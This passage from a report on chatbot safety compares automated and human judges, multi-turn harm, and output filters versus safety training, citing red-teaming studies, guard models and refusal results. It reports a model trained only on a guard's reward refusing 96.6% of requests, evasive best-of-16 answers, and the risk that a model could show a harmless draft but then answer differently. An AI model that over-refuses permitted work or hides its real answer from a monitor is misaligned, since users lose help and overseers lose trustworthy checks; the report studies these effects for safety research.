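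Automated judges can be too lenient or too strict. GPT-4 was far more lenient than native speakers in the 2024 multilingual study described earlier. The judge in *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) was too strict. In a sample of only 152 responses, people overruled it on about 11% of those it had labelled unsafe and under 2% of those it had labelled safe.

Borderline responses in many languages are harder still for guard models to judge. Zhao and colleagues tested guard models on responses written to be close to the limits of the benchmark's regional rules. Llama Guard 4 and the largest Qwen3Guard each caught 3% of the unsafe ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 44%, but it was given the relevant rule and the other two weren't. So part of the failure comes from different definitions of "unsafe", and some of the benchmark's labels are open to dispute. Even so, a developer using a guard that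 catches 3% of unsafe responses would measure an unsafe rate of 10% as 0.3%.

Automatic judges are more trustworthy on averages over many responses than on single responses. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that draw on retrieved documents, compared three automatic safety judges. They agreed only moderately on individual responses, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.66, but mostly showed the same overall trends. An automatic judge would probably have detected a fall as large as LaMDA's, from 12.0% to 5.4%. Developers still need human raters to detect a difference of a percentage point or two, or to measure changes in one language or one type of harm.

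### Harm that builds up over a conversation

LaMDA's unsafe rate is per response, and conversations contain many responses. If failures were independent, a user who provoked the pre-trained model for ten turns would have a 72% chance of getting at least one unsafe response, compared with 39% for the full LaMDA. A 60% reduction in the unsafe rate per response would therefore reduce the chance of an unsafe response in a ten-turn conversation by 46%.

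Failures probably aren't independent, and they seem to become more likely as a conversation goes on. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models from several developers gave fewer safe responses as users kept pressing them. Llama Guard 4 scored all the responses, and nobody has repeated the experiment with human raters.

A conversation can also be harmful when every response in it looks fine. Someone might ask for the steps of a dangerous procedure one at a time, each phrased as an innocent technical question. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a definition. Let g be a risk score that sees only one turn, t_i, and let G be a score that also sees the earlier turns. A conversation of this kind is unsafe as a whole, and

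$$\max_i g(t_i) < \tau \quad \text{but} \quad \max_i G(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) \ge \theta$$

where τ and θ are the thresholds for the two scores. The first condition means that a filter looking at single turns would let everything through.

LaMDA's classifier reads the context, so it works more like G. But its training labels record only whether the latest response breaks an objective, and the conversations had at most ten exchanges. Thoppilan and colleagues say that their approach misses slow effects, such as a user becoming dependent on the model. Reading the whole conversation isn't always enough. When Mishra and colleagues gave complete conversations to existing guard models, one picked out the harmful ones almost perfectly and another was mediocre. The harmless conversations came from a different source from the harmful ones, which may have made the task easier.

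Slow harm has been studied most carefully in mental health. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with conditions such as psychosis, mania or depression. In 810 conversations of up to ten turns, these simulated users tried to draw harmful behaviour out of nine chatbots, and a second model scored every turn. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply with the users who had mania or psychosis. It was often support that would be fine elsewhere, such as agreement or reassurance, but that made the particular user's problem worse. Chatbots showed much less of it with simulated users who had no mental health problem.

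Rating single responses is still reasonable, provided that raters see the conversation so far. The average score of a conversation's turns correlated at 0.87 with the score for the whole conversation, so turn-by-turn ratings captured most of the difference between good and bad conversations. Tests that use only one message miss far more. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that stepping in when a conversation first began to escalate reduced the concerning behaviour. A filter that removes the first bad response might therefore prevent some of the later ones. LaMDA's test couldn't detect this effect because it used only one response per context.

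Deciding what counts as harm is difficult. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate some of the turns. The correlation between the automatic judge and a clinician was 0.49, and between two clinicians it was 0.41. The judge can agree with a clinician more closely than another clinician does because its scores contain less random noise than one person's. If the clinicians' errors were independent, the judge's correlation with the average of a very large panel would be about 0.49/√0.41, or 0.77, which is useful but far from perfect.

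Rating whole conversations captures things that rating each response separately misses, such as whether the chatbot ever took a required action. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which covers teenagers' conversations about mental health, fails a chatbot if it never takes a required action. It also found that asking about one criterion at a time produced clear majorities more often. Agreement among three clinicians was still only 0.55 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and they often disagreed about whether a criterion applied at all.

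More careful instructions may not remove such differences. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the same chatbot responses about mental health, and each consistently applied a different standard. When they rated how well the responses kept to proper boundaries, one expert gave 332 of 360 the same low score, while another's scores ranged from 3 to 5. A classifier trained on the average of those ratings would learn a standard that none of the experts holds.

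## Filtering responses or training the model not to produce them

LaMDA's tests compared a tuned and filtered model with an untuned one, so they don't show whether training the generator to write safe responses, without a filter, would have worked better. Several other teams have tested filtering and training side by side.

### Facebook's comparison

Xu and colleagues at Facebook ran the broadest early comparison in 2020. They started from a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters and tried several remedies, some of them on a smaller model:

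- The two-stage system described earlier sends a stock reply when its separate classifier flags the user's message or the chatbot's response.
- Data cleaning removes flagged text before pre-training.
- With control tokens, a classifier marks every training example as safe or unsafe, and the generator learns what kind of response follows each mark. At run time, the software always supplies the "safe" mark.
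- Baked-in safety rewrites the training data. Wherever the classifier flags the last message or the response to it, the developers replace the response with a change of subject. The generator learns to change the subject by itself and needs no classifier at run time.

Unlike cleaning, baked-in safety gives the generator examples of how to reply to abuse.

To measure safety, the researchers had each system write the next response in 180 conversations where people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and asked three people to judge each response. To measure engagingness, they showed people two ordinary conversations, one with the altered chatbot and one with the original, and asked which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time.

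| System | Safe when provoked | Preferred to the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original BlenderBot | 55.0% | |
| Two-stage, standard classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| Two-stage, classifier trained on provoked conversations | 94.4% | 47% |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% |
| Topic filter alone | 73.3% | 37% |
| Baked-in, added by fine-tuning | 75.6% | 46% |
| Baked-in, from pre-training onwards | 68.3% | 45% |

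Only the topic filter, at 37%, had a significant loss of engagingness in this table. But adding the standard safety classifier to that filter brought the figure back to 50%, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

The fairest comparison is between the two-stage system's 87.2% and the baked-in system's 75.6%, because both use the same classifier, the first at run time and the second to rewrite the training data. The gap is 11.6 points, with a rough 95% interval of 4 to 20. With a second classifier, the two-stage system scored 83.9% and the baked-in one 78.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Filtering probably did better, but by an uncertain margin.

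The 94.4% is less decisive than it looks. The classifier was trained on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots, and the test conversations came from the same collection. The test included 30 conversations aimed at each of six chatbots, including the original and two baked-in versions, but none aimed at this system. Nobody used this better classifier to rewrite the training data, which might have improved the baked-in model too.

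It also still made mistakes. When a user asked the system about its least favourite country, it replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there, and the classifier did not filter out the reply.

### How training overshoots and wears off

The baked-in model has a setting that controls how often the rewritten examples appear in fine-tuning. These results are for Reddit conversations, where an older classifier flagged 10.0% of the original chatbot's responses:

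| Weight on rewritten examples | Responses flagged | Changes of subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 29.3% |
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 66.1% |

Xu and colleagues chose 1.5 for their tests with people. At that setting, the chatbot changed the subject in two thirds of the Reddit conversations, although cleaning had removed only about 30% of the Reddit training examples because they contained a flagged message or response. The generator had apparently learned to avoid far more than the classifier flagged. It changed the subject in only 0.2% of more polite conversations, so a test on ordinary chat would not have shown this.

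Fine-tuning can also undo safety training. The researchers pre-trained a 400-million-parameter model on rewritten data, and the classifier flagged only 0.05% of its responses to Reddit conversations. The figure rose to 13.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on polite conversations, with no rewritten examples. Mixing enough rewritten examples into the fine-tuning lowered it to 0.2%. Developers who fine-tune a safe model for an unrelated purpose therefore need to test its safety again.

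Cleaning the training data helped less. Removing individual flagged exchanges reduced the share of the small model's responses that were flagged to 5.8%, from 15.9%. Removing every author who was often offensive reduced it only to 11.1%, even though this discarded 70% of the data, because much of the abuse came from people who were usually polite.

Control tokens worked well until people provoked the model. On Reddit conversations, the "safe" token cut flagged responses from 16.1% to 6.1%, and a "calm" style cut them to 3.8%. But a chatbot can agree with something vile in a calm tone, and in the adversarial test, people judged 60.0% of the calm model's responses safe, against 62.2% with no style.

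### Best-of-16 against RLHF

These remedies all rely on a classifier's labels. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, made a similar comparison at Anthropic using human preferences. They had 324 American crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get harmful responses out of models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions:

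- The plain model had one example conversation in its context, to make it behave like a chatbot.
- The prompted model had learned from 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The best-of-16 model sampled 16 responses from the prompted model and kept those that a preference model scored as least harmful.
- The RLHF model started from the prompted model and trained to raise the same preference model's score.

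The crowdworkers didn't know which version they were talking to. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, and these choices also became training data for the preference model. Best-of-16 therefore had to supply its two best candidates rather than one. A product that sends only the top candidate might produce slightly less harmful responses.

Ganguli and colleagues measured success in two ways. Crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation, and the preference model scored every response. The researchers used the lowest response score as the score for the whole conversation.

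By the crowdworkers' ratings, best-of-16 was the hardest version to provoke at every model size. By the preference model's score, RLHF improved as the models grew and matched best-of-16 at 52 billion parameters. Prompting had looked effective in the team's earlier tests with fixed prompts, but once people could adapt, the prompted model was no harder to provoke than the plain one. Facebook's calm style also failed when people could adapt.

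The preference model's score is a poor way to compare the two methods. The same model picked the best-of-16 responses, supplied the reward for RLHF and then scored both, so any harm it can't detect would go unnoticed at all three stages. The researchers acknowledge that RLHF should score well by design. Xu and colleagues had already warned against this kind of test, and judged their two-stage systems only by human ratings.

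The crowdworkers' own ratings don't have this problem, and they support the good result for best-of-16. But they show no clear trend with size, so the finding that RLHF gets safer as models grow depends on the score that RLHF was trained to raise. The ratings are also noisy. Even after the researchers reduced them to yes or no, agreement between the crowdworker and three reviewers had a kappa of only 0.49.

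Best-of-16 responses also tended to be harmless because they were evasive. This is to be expected when candidates are ranked mainly by harmlessness, since the least harmful of 16 responses is often the least informative. The preference model also learned from helpfulness data, but evidently that wasn't enough to prevent evasiveness. LaMDA's design should have less of this problem because it ranks the safe candidates by quality.

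### Sparrow used both

DeepMind used both selection and training in Sparrow, a chatbot introduced in *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). Sparrow had rules against threats, hateful comments, harmful advice and claiming to be human, among other things. Participants tried to trick it into breaking these rules, and DeepMind used their conversations to train a rule model, a classifier that takes the text of a rule and a conversation and predicts whether Sparrow broke the rule. A separate preference model learned which answers people liked.

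The developers used both models to rerank candidate responses and as rewards in reinforcement learning. The preference model rewards useful responses, and the rule model penalizes responses that break the rules. This addresses the evasiveness of Anthropic's best-of-16, because a response with no useful content should get a low preference score.

Participants could still trick the finished Sparrow into breaking a rule 8% of the time, about a third as often as with the original dialogue model. Unlike LaMDA's test, this one let people adapt their tactics to the finished system. But the 8% is for reranking and reinforcement learning together, and DeepMind's announcement gives no figure for either alone, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

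### A guard model as filter or as reward

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the clearest recent comparison. Alibaba's developers used their guard models for both filtering and training on the same small chat model, Qwen3-4B. They filtered its responses with CARE, the method described earlier that lets the model try again when a streaming guard flags its text. They also trained the model by reinforcement learning, using the full-response guard to supply the reward.

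The simplest reward is 1 if the guard rates the response safe and 0 otherwise. The developers compared this with a hybrid reward, which adds a helpfulness score h from another model:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if the response is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if it is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A refusal can score at most −5 and an unsafe response at most −10. Refusing therefore usually scores higher than responding unsafely, but a safe, useful answer scores higher than refusing.

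All the training requests were harmful. The model wrote eight responses to each one, and the developers dropped requests where all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe, since these teach the model nothing about the difference. Here is the share of responses that two other models judged safe:

| Method | Larger Qwen model as judge | WildGuard as judge | Larger Qwen model, with written thinking |
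| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 47.5% | 64.7% | 43.8% |
| Run-time guard with retries | 85.7% | 95.7% | 72.0% |
| Training, hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 83.4% |
| Training, guard as only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.7% |

The run-time guard and the hybrid training did about equally well without written thinking, but the training did 11 points better with it. This fits the earlier finding that streaming guards are slower to detect harm in a model's written thinking.

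When a generator was trained only to satisfy a filter, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% (bottom row). The test had 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, so even if that rate covers the whole test, the generator must have refused at least 64% of the harmless requests. The hybrid reward lowered the refusal rate to 5.3%.

The refusing model's scores on ordinary maths, coding and science benchmarks hardly changed without written thinking, and its win rate on general requests fell only from 9.5% to 8.5%. A developer who looked only at safety and general ability would have judged the model excellent.

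Even the hybrid training lowered the model's score on a set of hard science questions, answered with written thinking, from 55.9% to 51.2%. A run-time guard can't cause this kind of damage because it doesn't change the generator's parameters.

### Drafting and checking before answering

Recent reasoning models can also be trained to do the filter's job within their own responses. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short summary of the answer they would give, then check that summary against written safety policies, and then write the final answer. The user sees only the final answer.

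The summary matters because a jailbreak can disguise a request much more easily than it can disguise the answer. LaMDA's filter has the same advantage, since it also judges responses rather than requests.

The researchers built 80,426 training examples from harmful and harmless requests, both plain and disguised. They needed an uncensored model to write the harmful draft answers, because ordinary models refused. They also made a version with reinforcement learning, which rewards safe drafts, safe final answers and useful replies to harmless requests. They compared these with an ordinary Llama model and with the same model behind a Llama Guard 3 filter. The safety scores are averages over plain harmful requests and seven kinds of jailbreak, from three automatic judges:

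| System | Llama Guard 3 | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 50.1 | 58.3 | 65.3 | 93.3% |
| Original with filter | 78.1 | 80.1 | 87.1 | 92.5% |
| Draft and check, ordinary fine-tuning | 90.5 | 91.6 | 95.8 | 95.0% |
| Draft and check, reinforcement learning | 99.3 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 96.8% |

Llama Guard 3 supplied the safety reward in the reinforcement learning, so its score of 99.3 is weak evidence, but the other two judges gave similar results. The trained model was safer than the filtered one and also refused fewer harmless requests, which answers the most obvious objection to training, that it makes a model refuse too much.

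The filter's score of 78.1 is strange because Llama Guard 3 is both the filter and the judge in that column. As the judge, it rated about a fifth of the delivered responses unsafe, even though it had passed them as the filter. The most likely explanation is that the filter received each response with the disguised request, while the judge received it with the plain request. If so, a guard that relied less on the user's wording would have done better.

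Llama Guard 3 was also a fairly weak filter. In Alibaba's tests on English responses, its average F1 was 70.7, against 83.9 for the largest Qwen3Guard. Cao and colleagues reasonably conclude from their results that run-time methods are not enough without safety training. But they tested a filter that checks one response and refuses if that response fails, not one that can choose among 16 candidates.

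A filter that can only block is especially bad for people in distress. The researchers trained their model to give supportive answers to requests about self-harm, and compared its answers with the filtered model's on 153 test cases. Two language models used as judges chose the trained model's answers 70% to 83% of the time. A filter that picks from several candidates could also send a supportive answer, but only if the generator had written one.

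Drafting takes time, so a Qwen model trained this way took 77 seconds to complete a maths test, compared with 58 for the original. On harmful requests it was nearly four times faster than the original, because it wrote short refusals instead of long harmful answers. Adding 1,000 ordinary examples without a draft to the training data taught the model to skip the check on normal requests, which cut the maths time to 62 seconds.

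Training again reduced ability somewhat. The Llama model's average score on maths, coding and general knowledge fell from 61.9 to 59.8 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 57.6 with reinforcement learning. The drafts can also contain harmful text, so the provider must hide them. Rewarding safe-looking drafts could in principle teach a model to write a harmless draft and then a different answer, but the high scores for final answers suggest that this didn't happen here.

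### What each approach costs

Ganguli and colleagues summarise the trade in computation: RLHF is expensive during training and cheap at run time, and best-of-16 is the reverse.

Generating 16 responses and delivering the best one (best-of-16) can soon use more computation than training the model with reinforcement learning. Suppose developers train on a million responses of 50 tokens each. Writing a token, scoring it with an equally large preference model and updating the generator take roughly as much computation as writing five tokens, so the training run takes about as much as writing 250 million. Best-of-16 writes 15 extra responses and scores all 16, which adds as much computation as writing 1,550 tokens for every response it delivers. Leaving out the computation needed to read the context, best-of-16 has used more than the training run after about 161,000 responses, which a popular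 chatbot would deliver within a day.

Most of that computation goes into generating extra candidate responses. A small guard model that checks a single response uses far less, so computation is a weak argument against that kind of filter.

Filters are much easier to adjust. If a threshold blocks too many questions about medicine, a developer can change it in minutes and reverse the change if it goes badly. With baked-in safety, each row of the table of weights above required its own training run. Sparrow's rule model is in between. Developers can try a new rule by writing it down, but they would have to check how well the model applies a rule it wasn't trained on.

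Training is easier to adjust than it was in 2020. Cao and colleagues found that 500 examples worked about as well as all 80,000, and a developer can write and check 500 examples in a few days. Retesting takes longer because training can change anything the model does, as with the lost points in maths and science.

Neither a filter nor safety training is permanent. Anyone with a copy of an open model can remove its filter, as Xu and colleagues complained, but their results show that ordinary fine-tuning can also undo the effects of safety training, even when nobody intends it.

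### When using both adds protection

A filter on a safety-trained model's responses only helps by catching the harmful ones that training failed to prevent. If it misses those too, it doesn't make the system any safer.

Suppose an untrained model would write 1,000 unsafe responses, of which 700 are obvious and 300 are subtle. Training prevents 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, and a filter catches the same proportions. These are the unsafe responses that reach users:

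| Protection | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter only | 70 | 210 | 280 |
| Training only | 70 | 210 | 280 |
| Both, with unrelated mistakes within each kind | 7 | 147 | 154 |
| Both, with identical mistakes | 70 | 210 | 280 |

Each layer alone lets through 28%. Together they let through 154 responses even in the good case, and in the bad case the filter is useless. If the layers failed independently, they would let through 28% of 28%, or 78 responses. The good-case figure is higher because the same responses are difficult for both layers.

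A filter may add little protection if the same classifier supplied the training reward, because the generator has learned to write whatever that classifier passes. After Cao and colleagues' reinforcement learning, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 0.7% of the responses, so it would remove almost nothing as a filter. LaMDA faced a milder version of this risk, since one classifier filtered both its training dialogue and its responses.

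Xu and colleagues' results show how well two layers can work together when they look for different things. The original chatbot's responses were unsafe 45.0% of the time. The standard safety classifier let through 28% of the unsafe responses, which left 12.8% of all responses unsafe, and the topic filter let through 59% of the unsafe responses. If the two filters' mistakes were unrelated, using both would leave 7.6% of all responses unsafe, and the measured figure was 7.8%. For the better safety classifier combined with the topic filter, the expected figure is 3.3% and the measured figure was 3.4%.

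The numbers of responses are small, but the match makes sense because the topic filter learned to recognise subjects such as politics, drugs and medical advice from forums where people discuss them, while the safety classifier learned to recognise abuse. The safety classifier flagged fewer than 10% of the messages in conversations about sensitive topics.

This evidence concerns two filters rather than a filter and a trained generator. Xu and colleagues didn't test their baked-in model with a classifier behind it, and Ganguli and colleagues didn't test their RLHF model with best-of-16. But the same reasoning should apply. A developer who has trained a generator with one guard model should filter its responses with another, preferably from a different company and trained on different data, and count how many of the remaining unsafe responses the second model catches.

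A good filter also becomes less worthwhile as training improves, because a larger share of its flags are false alarms. If training cuts the unsafe rate to 0.1%, a filter that catches 70% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones blocks about 71 safe responses for every unsafe one. That may be acceptable if the filter is meant to block instructions that could kill people, but not if it is meant to block mild profanity.

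Developers who train their generators well should therefore keep strict filters for the most serious harms and relax or drop the rest. Google's current settings for Gemini follow this pattern, with the adjustable filters off by default and the blocks on core harms always active.
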